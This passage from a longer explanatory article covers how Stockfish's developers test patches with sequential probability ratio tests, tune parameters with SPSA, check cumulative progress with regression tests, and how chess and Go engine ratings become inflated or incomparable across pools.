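The LLR is positive when the measured gain is closer to the upper hypothesis, and it grows with the number of games. Here the hypotheses are 2 apart and their midpoint is 1.5, so the LLR is 184,664 × 2 × (2.46 − 1.5)/120,700, or 2.94, which matches the record.

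If the tester had compared the same hypotheses about the gain but treated the games as independent, the variance would have been 2.65 times as large and the LLR only about 1.1, so the test would have had to continue.

The size of the gain is still quite uncertain. An ordinary 95% margin of error, uncorrected for how the test stopped, is about 0.7 Elo points either side of the estimate of 1.11.

### Stockfish's hypotheses

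Testers call the two hypotheses the bounds of a test. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives Stockfish's bounds as [0, 2] for short games and [0.5, 2.5] for long ones. For simplifications, which remove code or make it clearer, the bounds are [−1.75, 0.25] at both lengths.

These bounds were still in use in 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists a patch that passed two tests in very long games. The patch's author described [0, 2] as the bounds for short games and [0.5, 2.5] as those for long games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) lists a change from 24 August that passed at both time limits with [−1.75, 0.25].

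Under the conditions of Pollock's example, the long-game bounds correspond to gains of about 0.2 and 1.1 ordinary Elo points. A patch with no effect is at the lower bound in short games, so it passes 5% of the time. In long games it is below the lower bound and passes only 1.2% of the time. If the two results are independent, it passes both stages about once in 1,700 attempts. A patch worth two normalized points at both time limits passes both about 77% of the time.

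The short stage saves a lot of computing time. A patch with no effect fails after about 160,000 short games on average, or roughly 55 days on one processor core. If the project sent every patch straight to long games, rejecting the same patch would take about 116,000 games, or about 240 days on one core.

One change from 2025 passed after 134,144 short games with a measured gain of 2.6 normalized points, then failed after 75,360 long games with a measured loss of 1.0. Stockfish's developers added it to the engine anyway, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025). In the patch's description, the patched engine found 3,437 of the forced checkmates in a set of 6,554 positions, against 3,337 for the existing version, which may be why the developers wanted it. A patch that passes can also be rejected, because it still needs a review, and the developers ask for a larger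 benefit from complicated patches.

A simplification faces a much easier test. If it has no effect on strength, it passes each stage about 90% of the time, and both about 81% of the time. Useless code is therefore very hard to add to Stockfish but fairly easy to remove. The developers accept some risk of losing strength to make the program easier to understand and change. They require prior approval for most other uses of the easier test, so that it doesn't become people's "preferred toy".

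One simplification in August 2025 passed its short test after 236,896 games, with 61,683 wins and as many losses, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1810* (2025). The midpoint of the bounds is −0.75, so an even score counts as evidence for the upper bound, and the formula gives an LLR of 236,896 × 2 × 0.75/120,700, or 2.94. Under the ordinary short-game bounds, the same games would have given an LLR of −3.9, well past the limit for failing.

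A simplification can pass while losing more games than it wins. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026), one passed in long games with 65,927 wins and 65,943 losses. A simplification that truly weakens the engine by three quarters of a normalized point, or about a third of an ordinary one, has an even chance of passing each stage. Many such losses could add up, so the project also needs to check the engine's overall progress.

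The choice of bounds can affect a test's result more than the games do. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) describes a change whose long games gave an LLR of −0.64 with [0, 2] and 7.72 with [−1.75, 0.25]. The measured gain was about 0.87 normalized points, just below the midpoint of the first pair. The games therefore provide little evidence about whether the true gain is nearer 0 or 2, but very strong evidence against a loss of 1.75.

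### How long a test takes

The length of a test depends on the patch's true gain and the distance between the bounds. In each of Stockfish's three pairs, the bounds are two normalized points apart, so a test takes equally long with any pair if the gain is in the same place relative to the bounds.

With bounds two points apart, each game moves the LLR up or down at random by about 2/347.4, or 0.0058. If the true gain is exactly halfway between the bounds, the LLR has no tendency to rise or fall, so it reaches a limit only by chance. On average, it takes n² random steps to get n steps away from the starting point. The limit of 2.94 is about 511 steps away, so the test takes about 260,000 games on average. Playing that many long games would take about a year and a half on one core.

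If the true gain equals the upper bound, the LLR rises by an average of 2/120,700, or 0.0000166, per game. The test ends at +2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final LLR is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0000166 gives an average test length of about 160,000 games. A patch whose true gain equals the lower bound takes equally long to fail.

The same reasoning gives the chance of passing for any gain. The odds are even at the midpoint, and each additional normalized point multiplies them by 19. For the long-game bounds, with ordinary Elo converted as in Pollock's example, the results are:

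| True gain, normalized Elo | Ordinary Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3% | 88,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 116,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 160,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 19% | 223,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 262,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 81% | 223,000 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 95% | 160,000 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | over 99.9% | 59,000 |

A match of fixed length with the same two error rates would need about 327,000 games. The tester would accept any patch that finished above the midpoint between the two bounds. To limit both errors to 5%, each bound has to be 1.645 standard errors from the midpoint, which puts the bounds 3.29 standard errors apart. Since the bounds differ by 2, the standard error has to be 2/3.29, or about 0.61. The standard error of a normalized gain is 347.4 divided by the square root of the number of games, so it reaches that value after about 327,000 games.

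The SPRT therefore needs about half as many games when the true gain equals one of the bounds, and about a fifth fewer in the worst case. Hair made the same comparison for a different pair of hypotheses in *SPRT and Engine testing* in 2010, before Fishtest existed. He expected the SPRT to need about 7,490 rounds, roughly half the 15,290 of a fixed-length test. He also wondered why so few testers worried about rejecting good changes. He estimated that a run of 30,000 games could miss a real improvement of 5 or 6 Elo points at least 20% of the time.

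These are averages, and an SPRT has no maximum length. If the true gain is at the midpoint, about 27% of tests take longer than the fixed-length match would have, and about one in nine takes more than twice the average. In August 2026, a patch that fetched some data from memory slightly earlier needed 480,448 short games to pass, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026). Its measured gain was 1.4 normalized points (0.7 ordinary points), not far above the midpoint of 1 normalized point.

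Moving the bounds further apart shortens a test, because the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests [0, 3] for the top 30 engines, [0, 5] for the top 200 and [0, 10] for the rest. If those figures are in normalized Elo, a test with [0, 10] takes about 10,500 games at the midpoint, which one person with one computer can manage. Developers of weaker engines can use such wide bounds because they still have larger improvements to find.

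Stockfish has instead moved its bounds closer together. The short-game bounds in the 2013 thread were about six normalized points apart under the conditions of that test. In August 2020 the project set its bounds in ordinary Elo, at [−0.5, 1.5] for short games and [0.25, 1.75] for long ones. These were about 4 and 4.4 normalized points apart in the tests that Next Chess Move recorded that month. The bounds are now two points apart, so for a patch in the same place relative to the bounds, a short test takes about nine times as many games as in 2013 and four times as many as in 2020.

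## Producing many changes and checking that the gains add up

Tests this long are a greater burden because hardly any patches pass. For version 15, released in 2022, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%.

The people who write these patches know the engine well, but they can't tell in advance which ones will work. By Van den Bergh's rough account in the forum thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020), the true gains of submitted patches had at one time followed a bell curve with an average of −1 Elo and a standard deviation of 1. On that curve, 16% of patches help, and about 2% gain more than 1 Elo.

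The project makes up for this by trying many ideas. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in the year before version 15, or about five million for each change the team kept. At the speeds given earlier, a billion games would take one processor core about 950 years if they were all short and 5,700 years if they were all long. By May 2024, Fishtest had run about 7.6 billion games in total.

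In the year before Stockfish 11, one volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data centre to Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system. At its peak, Fishtest had 17,466 cores playing 25,600 games a minute, according to the Stockfish team. By version 16, Stockfish's tests could run on tens of thousands of cores.

### Tuning numbers with small matches

Some improvements don't require an idea about chess. An engine contains many numbers that nobody can work out from first principles, such as how bad a move must look before the search skips it. Fishtest can adjust them with an algorithm called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* describe in simplified form. Fishtest plays two games between a version with the number shifted up by c and a version with it shifted down by c. It then moves the number towards the winner:

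new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses)

The wins and losses are those of the version with the higher number, and r controls how much the number changes. Suppose the number is 100, c is 10 and r is 0.002. A version with 110 plays a version with 90. If the version with 110 wins one game and draws the other, the number rises to 100 + 10 × 0.002 × 1 = 100.02. If it loses both games, the number falls to 99.96.

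The result of a single step is almost pure chance. If the version with 110 is 2 Elo points stronger, it averages only 0.0115 more wins than losses in two games. Over 30,000 steps, this adds up to about 345 more wins than losses. If half the games are draws, chance typically raises or lowers that total by about 173. With c and r held constant, the number would rise by about 7, give or take 3.5, as long as the version with the higher number kept its advantage.

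SPSA can tune many numbers in the same games. It shifts each number up or down at random, plays one small match between the two opposite sets of shifts, and uses the result to update every number. A bad shift in one number can lose the match and cause another number to be updated in the wrong direction, but the shifts change from match to match, so these errors tend to cancel. They cancel slowly, and according to the guidelines, tuning many numbers at once produces a lot of random change. Numbers that rarely affect a game may hardly move.

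Both c and r shrink during the run. At step k,

c = c0 / (1 + k)^γ

a = a0 / (A + 1 + k)^α

r = a / c²

One extra win changes the number by c × r, which equals a/c. If γ is 0.1, α is 0.6 and A is 0, then after 10,000 steps the shift is 40% of its original size and the change per extra win is 1% of its original size. The number can therefore change a lot early on and then settle. If the shift is too small, though, the two versions play almost equally well and the results are nearly all noise. Stockfish's developers advise stopping a run if the numbers have barely changed after a few thousand games.

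Tuned numbers still have to pass the usual tests. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-0948* (2025) records a set of numbers tuned over 60,000 long games. Testing the resulting patch took more than four times as many games, with 167,488 short games and 61,068 long ones to pass, and another 50,380 at three minutes a side to check that it did no harm.

Tuning an engine at one speed can also weaken it at another. In August 2025, a regression test with very long thinking times showed a loss. The developer Stefan Geschwentner suspected some terms he had recently added to the search after tuning them in short games, so he removed them. The engine without them passed two tests at the very long time limit, one with the usual short-game bounds and one with the long-game bounds, by about 2 Elo points in each (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1730* (2025)).

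### Learning from another engine's scores

SPSA would be far too slow for a neural network with millions of weights, because each small match provides so little information. To train a network, the developers need a target for every position, which they get from another engine.

Suppose Leela estimates White's expected score in some position at 70% and Stockfish's network estimates it at 60%. The error is 0.10, or 0.01 when squared. The training program slightly changes every weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. If the network's estimate rises to 60.1%, the squared error falls to 0.0098. The program repeats this for an enormous number of positions, without anyone having to know whether Leela's estimates are right, and the network gradually learns to score positions that were not in its training data.

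According to the Stockfish team, the training targets for its first network, in 2020, came from searches of moderate depth. For version 14, a year later, Leela's developers supplied billions of positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The network in Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, the team rescored all the training positions with a strong Leela network, so that every target came from the same source.

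A network trained this way can be part of an engine that is stronger than its teacher. Leela's networks are large and slow, while Stockfish's is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second. It can choose better moves with a slightly worse copy of Leela's evaluations because it applies them to far more positions.

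A network trained to match Leela's scores also copies its mistakes. If Leela overrates a certain kind of attack, a network that overrates it too gets a perfect training score. The developers therefore test a new network in short and long games against the current one, as they would any other patch, rather than accepting it because it matches Leela closely. Leela learned from the results of games it played against itself, so its scores are also based on wins and losses.

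### Useless patches that pass

A test that works as designed can still accept many useless patches when developers run it on thousands of them. If 50 of 1,000 patches help and the other 950 make no difference, a test with a 5% error rate in both directions accepts about 47 of the good patches and about 47 of the useless ones. Half of the accepted patches are then useless. A second, independent test of the accepted patches leaves about 45 good ones and 2 useless ones.

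One such test would be far too weak for the number of changes Fishtest handles. If all 13,000 changes tested for version 15 had been useless, about 650 would still have passed the test, more than three times as many as the team kept. About eight would pass both of today's stages.

A developer can't use the results of passing tests to tell which of the patches that passed are useless. Every passing sequence of games is about 19 times as probable for a patch at the upper bound as for one at the lower bound. Because this factor is the same for every sequence, the useless patches that pass have the same mix of scores and match lengths as the good ones.

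For the same reason, the measured gains of accepted patches tend to be too high. With the short-game bounds of 0 and 2, the formula for the log-likelihood ratio can be turned round to give the measured gain at the moment a patch passes:

measured gain ≈ 1 + 177,400 / N

A patch that passes after 60,000 games has a measured gain of about 4.0 normalized Elo, and one that passes after 300,000 has a measured gain of 1.6. No patch can pass with a measured gain below 1, whatever its true gain. Useless patches that pass take about 160,000 games on average, and a patch that passes after that many games has a measured gain of 2.1.

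A useless patch has a 5% chance of passing one short test, but if a developer tries five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to 23%. Trying variations until one looks significant is known as p-hacking. The limit of four or five tries per idea reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Developers sometimes combine patches that failed with slightly positive scores and test them together, since two real gains that are too small to pass alone may pass as a pair. But with hundreds of failed patches to choose from, someone could keep trying combinations until one passed by luck. Stockfish's guidelines therefore allow at most two patches per combination, and only trivial ones such as changed numbers. Developers must submit new ideas one at a time, because a bad idea could pass if it were tested together with a good one.

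### Measuring the total

A developer can't measure an engine's total improvement by adding up the gains of its accepted patches, because the measured gains tend to be too high and simplifications can pass their tests despite losing a little strength. Stockfish 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 14, an average of only 0.18 points for each of the 200 changes between the two versions.

Patches also affect one another. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020) includes new measurements of early futility pruning, a search rule that skips lines that look very unlikely to matter. The rule measured 50 Elo points, up from 30 in an older test. The rule's code had not changed, but its thresholds and other parts of the search had. Two patches could also weaken each other, for example if both fix the same mistake.

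The project therefore relies on its regression tests to measure the total gain. In August 2020 it ran two tests of 40,000 games each, one at 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move on a single core and the other at 30 seconds plus 0.3 seconds per move on eight cores, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020). By 2025 the tests had 60,000 games and a margin of error of about 1.3 Elo points. Because the number of games is fixed in advance, the measured gain isn't biased upwards in the same way.

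*SF Progression since Fishtest inception* gives good evidence that the gains from many small changes added up over Fishtest's first years, at least in games between versions of Stockfish. Hair played 57 versions from 2012 to 2016 against one another, with 100 games for each pairing and 159,600 in all. Stockfish 2.3.1, the last release before Fishtest, finished 470 Elo points below the version from December 2016. Ranking the versions by strength put them nearly in order of date, and most of the exceptions were smaller than the margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

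Attributing a gain or a loss to one kind of patch is much harder. Zenmastur (2019) argued in *Stockfish 10 was released 29.11.2018* that simplifications were weakening Stockfish too much. Next Chess Move, a website that tests every development version in 20,000 games against an old release, had ratings from before and after each simplification. Zenmastur added up the changes from June to December 2019 and got a loss of 24.5 Elo points.

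Van den Bergh repeated the sum and found almost the same loss, but showed that it could be noise. The 36 simplifications fell into 23 unbroken runs. Within a run, the rating after one simplification is also the rating before the next, so the middle measurements cancel and only the first and last count. That leaves 46 measurements, each with an error of about 3.8 points, so the combined error is √46 × 3.8, or 25.8 points. He also suspected that someone had picked the starting date because June contained some unusually bad results.

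Figures that Uri Blass had posted in the same thread support Van den Bergh. The measured gains from simplifications between December 2018 and May 2019 add up to about 18 points, but removing code is very unlikely to have made Stockfish that much stronger. Alayan, another participant, pointed out that the project had several times tested a group of simplifications by undoing them all together, and had found almost no difference. Such a match measures the combined effect once, instead of adding up 46 separate measurements.

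### Five patches removed in January 2020

Shortly before releasing version 11 in January 2020, the project changed its bounds to catch more patches with small gains. Later that month, a regression test showed that the engine had become weaker since the release, although each new patch meant to add strength had passed its tests in both short and long games.

The developers took five recent patches and tested the engine without each one. The patches made small changes, for instance to the penalty for a trapped rook and to what the engine remembers about captures it has skipped. Joost VandeVondele, one of the maintainers, gave the results when he removed all five on 31 January (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020)). In long games they were as follows, with the Elo gains calculated from the scores:

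| Patch removed | Games | Wins without it | Losses without it | Elo gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic complexity | 38,675 | 4,941 | 4,866 | 0.7 |
| Bonus for earlier best moves | 16,920 | 2,161 | 2,055 | 2.2 |
| Restricted pieces | 34,784 | 4,551 | 4,466 | 0.8 |
| Memory of skipped captures | 22,177 | 2,854 | 2,757 | 1.5 |
| Trapped rook | 97,332 | 12,492 | 12,466 | 0.1 |
| All five together | 7,829 | 1,079 | 964 | 5.1 |

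The engine did better without each patch, in the short games as well. After the removal, a new regression test showed no difference from version 11. VandeVondele announced that the project would make its bounds stricter. Over the next few days, the developers removed two more patches, both of which had been part of version 11.

A patch can pass its tests without being a real improvement. The bonus for earlier best moves passed, but it probably had very little effect on playing strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200128-1528* (2020) reports that it gained 3.7 Elo points in 13,302 short games and 3.9 in 15,797 long ones, three days before it was removed. In the removal tests, it lost 0.9 and 2.2 points. Each match stopped when its results favoured the change under test, so the first two were biased towards the patch and the last two towards its removal. When the tests are combined,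 the patch gained 0.8 points in the long games, with a margin of error of about 1.9, and was within 0.1 of zero in the short ones.

Removing the five patches one at a time gave gains that sum to 5.3 points, close to the 5.1 gained by removing all five at once. Deberger wondered on the forum whether the case would overturn the assumption that small, independent changes add up, but there is little sign of that in these results. If the patches had been fine on their own and had only clashed with one another, removing them one at a time would probably not have produced this pattern. The error margins are large, though, at nearly 4 points for the combined test alone.

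The participants disagreed about the cause. One of them, lucasart, blamed p-hacking and developers who "abuse the notion of 'simplification' to commit anything". Alayan replied that the five patches had passed testing as gains in strength, not as simplifications. lucasart then questioned the new statistics based on game pairs, because the tests had ended surprisingly quickly, and complained that the bounds for short games provided "almost no filtering".

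Van den Bergh defended the statistics, writing that anyone could check them by simulation, and he published a faster program for doing so. The length of a sequential test varies a lot, so a few quick passes don't show that something is wrong. He also pointed out that most submitted patches are at best neutral.

lucasart was right about the bounds. They were −1 and 3 Elo points in short games and 0 and 2 in long ones, so a useless patch had a 19% chance of passing the first stage and a 5% chance of passing the second. About one in 107 passed both. Under the earlier bounds, which lucasart gave as 0 and 5 for both stages, it was one in 400. With the bounds that the project had adopted by August 2020 it was about one in 280, and it is now about one in 1,700.

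Even so, loose bounds don't seem to explain the whole episode. If patches had followed Van den Bergh's curve, about 2% would have passed both stages in January 2020, and only about 4% of those would have weakened the engine. Those that passed would have gained about one Elo point on average. Removing a patch that good would have had only a 3 or 4% chance of passing both removal tests, yet all five removals passed. Either the ideas had become worse than his curve implies, or developers had tried so many variations that the true error rates were well above the nominal ones.

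### The stalled progress of 2025

Stockfish 17.1 came out at the end of March 2025, with a gain of up to 20 Elo points over its predecessor. Five months later, Jouni matched it against the latest development version in 400 games (*Stockfish 5 months progress?*). Version 17.1 won 100, lost 99 and drew 201. As Blass pointed out, 400 games can't detect a small gain. But Jouni also cited Next Chess Move's tests of 20,000 games and the project's own regression tests of 60,000, which had shown no progress either.

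Patches kept passing during these months, including the April search adjustment that needed 400,470 long games. Their gains were evidently so small, or so nearly cancelled by losses elsewhere, that half a year of patches produced no measurable improvement in a match that could detect a difference of a point or two. Without the regression tests, the list of accepted patches would have looked like steady improvement.

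The stall ended on 12 November, when the developers added a new kind of network that receives information about which pieces attack which others (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). Ten days later they retuned the search's numerical settings, which had been chosen for the old network. The retuned version was no better in short games but gained more as thinking time increased (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656*, 2025).

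By the end of the month, Stockfish's lead over Stockfish 17 in regression tests had risen from 32 to 44.8 Elo points on one core, and from 29 to 40.5 on eight. Users posted these figures in Jouni's thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) and soon disagreed about what had caused the jump. Jouni wrote "Nobody knows" and called Stockfish's development "pure trial and error".

Pohl attributed the gain to the new network and to a change in how the engine uses memory, which lets several copies of Stockfish on one machine share a single copy of the network. Sharing makes each copy of Stockfish faster, which helps on Fishtest, where volunteers' machines play many games at once, but does little for someone who runs one copy at home. Jouni objected that the memory change had gained nothing in Next Chess Move's tests. Pohl answered that those tests run each engine on eight threads, while the benefit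 appears when each engine runs on one thread.

If Pohl is right about that, the network probably accounts for most of the jump, because the result rose almost as much on eight cores as on one. Pohl's own tests against other engines are consistent with this. In January 2026, in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026), he rated the development version 22 points above Stockfish 17.1, with an error of about 4 points in each rating.

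The developers may also use the regression tests to decide when to release a new version. In *SF18 finally coming* (Jouni, 2026), Pohl wrote that, as far as he understood, the team waits until the engine leads the last full release by 100 normalized Elo points in both tests. Version 18 was released soon afterwards. Stockfish 19, in September 2026, brought nearly as large a gain as version 18, although Pohl had expected progress to stall again once the developers finished tuning the new network.

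## Reading engine ratings: self-play, pools and inflation

Stockfish's regression tests measure how far one version is ahead of another. Outside the project, people usually quote a single rating for an engine, which depends on the list it comes from. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), a post from the volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), put Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and at 3829 in Chess324, which uses 324 different starting positions.

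### Pools and anchors

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the formula puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. Ratings of 200, 100 and 0 fit these results, and so do 3800, 3700 and 3600. The tester therefore fixes the rating of one player, called the anchor, and calculates the others from it.

A rating pool is the set of players whose games against each other determine a rating scale. If the players in one pool never meet those in another, a tester could add 500 points to everyone in the first pool without contradicting any result, so comparing ratings across the two pools is meaningless.

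The two CCRL lists are separate pools, so the 264-point difference between Stockfish's ratings doesn't show whether it plays Fischer Random chess better than standard chess. Gaps between engines on the same list do measure their relative strength. Dragon 3.3, an engine from the Komodo team, is 95 points behind Stockfish 18 on both lists. Reckless, another engine, is 8 points ahead of Stockfish on one list and 7 behind on the other, and both differences are within the ratings' margin of error.

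In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (January 2026) pointed out that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 in blitz and 3600 in slower games, and concluded that at least one rating list had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the lists are unconnected pools and that each can rank its own players correctly. Fast games also spread the ratings further apart, because weaker engines make more mistakes for stronger ones to exploit. Testers could connect the lists by playing games between them, but Kominek says the CCRL testers have shown no interest.

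A program's rating also depends on its hardware. When the Swedish list switched to faster computers in 2008, its average program gained about 120 points, according to a report that AI Impacts quotes. Comparing engines is harder when they need different kinds of hardware. Stockfish runs on an ordinary processor, while Leela needs a graphics card to play at full strength, and testers have no agreed way to match the two kinds of hardware.

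### How much stronger is Stockfish 18?

Stockfish's developers report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17. An independent rating list from February 2026 puts the two versions only 3 points apart, at 3803 and 3800. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, by a third tester, Schröder, reports a gain of 28 points, but over the intermediate version 17.1.

The 28 points are consistent with the developers' figure of 46, because version 17.1 had already gained up to 20 points over version 17, which leaves about 26. The close match is partly luck, since "up to" describes the best result in a set of tests, and Schröder used different opponents. He played 27,000 games, 3,000 against each of nine engines, only one of which was an older Stockfish.

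Schröder's own games also show how much the opponent matters. In 3,000 games against Stockfish 17.1, Leela scored 55.8%, a lead of about 40 rating points. In another 3,000 against Stockfish 18, it scored 49.3% and was about 5 points behind. Against Leela alone, Stockfish therefore gained about 45 points between the two versions, rather than 28. Chance could easily account for 9 of those 45 points, but probably not for the whole 17-point difference.

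The 3-point gap needs another explanation, because every engine in that list was a version of Stockfish or a close relative, and self-play usually makes gains look larger. Each version played 1,176 games, and its rating has a stated error of 5 points, so the true gap under those conditions could be about 10 points but is very unlikely to be 46. The most likely cause is the choice of openings. Version 17 drew 74% of its games and version 18 drew 73%, and draws hide differences in strength. The developers' figure almost certainly comes from games with unbalanced openings.

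More thinking time also reduces the gains. Pohl (2026) gave each engine 30 minutes per game plus 5 seconds per move, used unbalanced openings and had each older version play 3,000 games against Stockfish 19. He compared the older versions by their scores against it.

| Versions compared | Stockfish developers' figure (up to) | Pohl, long games | List of Stockfish versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 over 16 | 46 | 35 | 25 |
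| 17.1 over 17 | 20 | 11 | – |
| 18 over 17 | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| 19 over 18 | 44 | 30 | – |

Pohl's differences have errors of about 8 to 11 points, so his figure for version 17.1 might be mostly noise. But he found a smaller gain than the developers in every row. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. Someone who analyses games with long thinking times should expect a gain closer to Pohl's.

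### Errors that add up

Rating inflation occurs when ratings rise more than the playing strength they are supposed to measure. The term covers several problems with different remedies. Errors can add up when testers rate each version only against the one before. Real gains in self-play can shrink against other opponents. A whole rating list can drift away from the human scale that its anchor was meant to match.

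The ratings of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) clearly show how errors can add up. The project trains a long series of networks, and in 2018 its website rated each new network by a quick match against the previous one. The chart set the first network to 0 and added up the rating differences. According to the project's FAQ, ratings on this chart are not comparable even between two training runs.

In *Self Elo*, Borrmann (2018) simulated 100 networks, each one point stronger than the last, with 450 games per match and 40% draws. Each match result is typically off by about 12.7 points. A self-play rating chart adds up these errors along with the gains, and the total of random errors typically grows with the square root of their number. After 100 networks the typical error is 12.7 × √100, or 127 points, which is more than the true gain of 100. About one in five such charts would end lower than it began.

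*Lc0 training* describes something like this happening to Leela Chess Zero in the autumn of 2018, when its self-play rating dropped a long way between networks 21600 and 21900. Over the same stretch, Leela's results against outside engines rose or held steady. These included matches against engines with known CCRL ratings and quick matches against Stockfish 9, with Leela limited to 100 positions per move. Over 300 matches of the size Borrmann assumed, chance alone would typically move the self-play chart about 220 points up or down.

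A mathematician in the same discussion proposed playing every new network against one fixed reference network, and replacing the reference only when it had become too weak by comparison. Under Borrmann's assumptions, the measured rating difference between any two networks would then typically be off by about 18 points, no matter how many networks came between them. Stockfish's regression tests similarly keep the same older release as the opponent for many months.

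### Gains that shrink against other opponents

Random error doesn't explain every difference between ratings. In *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* (July 2018), Laskos compared two Leela networks eleven steps apart in a training run. The later one had gained about 270 points in self-play but was only 50 to 60 points better against conventional engines.

Laskos played only 200 games with each network, so his measurement could be off by about 55 points. If the eleven self-play matches were like those in Borrmann's simulation, their sum could be off by about 80 points. The combined error is roughly 100 points, less than half of the gap Laskos found. Most of the gap was therefore probably real, meaning that the later network did beat the earlier one by far more than it improved against other opponents. A network that learns from games against itself gets a lot of practice at exploiting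 the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Kominek first played many versions of Stockfish against one another, with each engine allowed up to 262,144 positions per move, and used those games to put them on a common scale. Above that limit, he played each version only against itself, giving one copy more positions than the other, and added up the rating gains. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 on this scale, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600, even though, as Kominek pointed out, the newer versions would beat the older ones easily in a match.

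He traced the difference to draws. From some of his starting positions, the versions with a neural network could always hold a draw, however much further the opponent searched. This limits how large a rating gap can get. If a fraction f of games are certain draws, the weaker side scores at least f/2, so the largest possible gap is

largest gap = 400 × log10((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

With half the games certain to be drawn, the limit is 191 points, and with 80% it is 70 points. The older versions had no such guaranteed share of draws and kept losing to copies of themselves that searched further, so their ratings kept rising. Playing different versions against each other at every level would have prevented the error, as Kominek himself concluded. When he later matched Stockfish 11 against Stockfish 10, with about 537 million positions per move for each, version 11 scored 55.6%, although the self-play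 scale had rated it lower.

### Leela Zero and the opponent that gained 882 points

Leela Zero, a program for the board game Go, had both problems. By the summer of 2018 its rating was around 12,000, while people quoted 4,700 for a version of AlphaGo that had beaten top professionals. *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a forum thread started by chut, explains how this happened. The scale set random play at 0, and the project added up each new network's gain over its predecessor.

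The project also played some of its networks against ELF v0, a fixed network from another Go project. After each match, the website calculated ELF v0's rating from its score and the Leela Zero network's known rating.

| Date (2018) | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score | ELF's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
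| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Between May and the end of July, ELF's rating rose by 882 points, although the network did not change. Taken literally, this means that ELF in July would score 99.4% against the same network in May. Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points over that period, so it gained only 232 points relative to ELF, about a fifth of its nominal gain. By 25 August, Leela Zero had gained 1,506 points on its own scale and 322 relative to ELF.

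The rule for accepting networks explains part of the difference. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of a test match of about 400 games. A network of equal strength has about one chance in 39 of passing, and when it does, the scale rises by at least 35 points with no gain in strength. Unlucky results don't cancel this out, because the project discarded the networks that failed. In the chess version of Leela, every new network went on the chart, so errors could lower ratings as well as raise them.

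The numbers in the table suggest that luck played a large part. Leela Zero was promoted about 41 times between the first and last rows, with an average recorded gain of 36 points, barely above the 35 needed to pass. Against ELF, it gained an average of only about 8 points per promotion. A network that is 8 points stronger than the current one has about a 7% chance of passing such a test, and if it passes, its recorded gain will be at least 35 points.

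Bill Spight, another participant, suggested instead that successive Leela Zero networks may have improved in the skills that matter against each other while keeping weaknesses that ELF could exploit. Matches against ELF alone can't separate this from luck, since either would make Leela Zero gain less against ELF than on its own rating scale. Matches against a fixed outside opponent are still enough to reveal the inflation, whatever its cause.

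### When one number is not enough

A rating system gives each player in a pool a single number and uses those numbers to predict the score between any two players. This works only if differences in strength add up, so that if A is 100 points better than B, and B is 100 points better than C, then A is 200 points better than C.

Leela failed this test in September 2018. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos describes playing one Leela network against three top engines and then against three engines that were five years older and about 300 points weaker. He calculated a rating of 3322 for Leela from the first set of games and 3137 from the second. Each set had only 72 games, but the 185-point difference was well outside his 69-point margin of error.

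Branko Radovanović gave the example of an engine that crashes in 20% of its games. Suppose it would otherwise score 50% against an equal opponent and 85% against one that is 300 points weaker. The crashes reduce these scores to 40% and 68%. The first score makes the engine look 70 points weaker than it is, and the second about 170 points weaker. Leela didn't crash, but it sometimes made severe tactical blunders, even against engines it was otherwise outplaying. Christopher Whittington noticed that in one online competition Leela lost about as often to the weak engines as to the strong ones.

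Engines can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Such results are called non-transitive, and no set of ratings can predict them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) shows how to split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic part that they can't.

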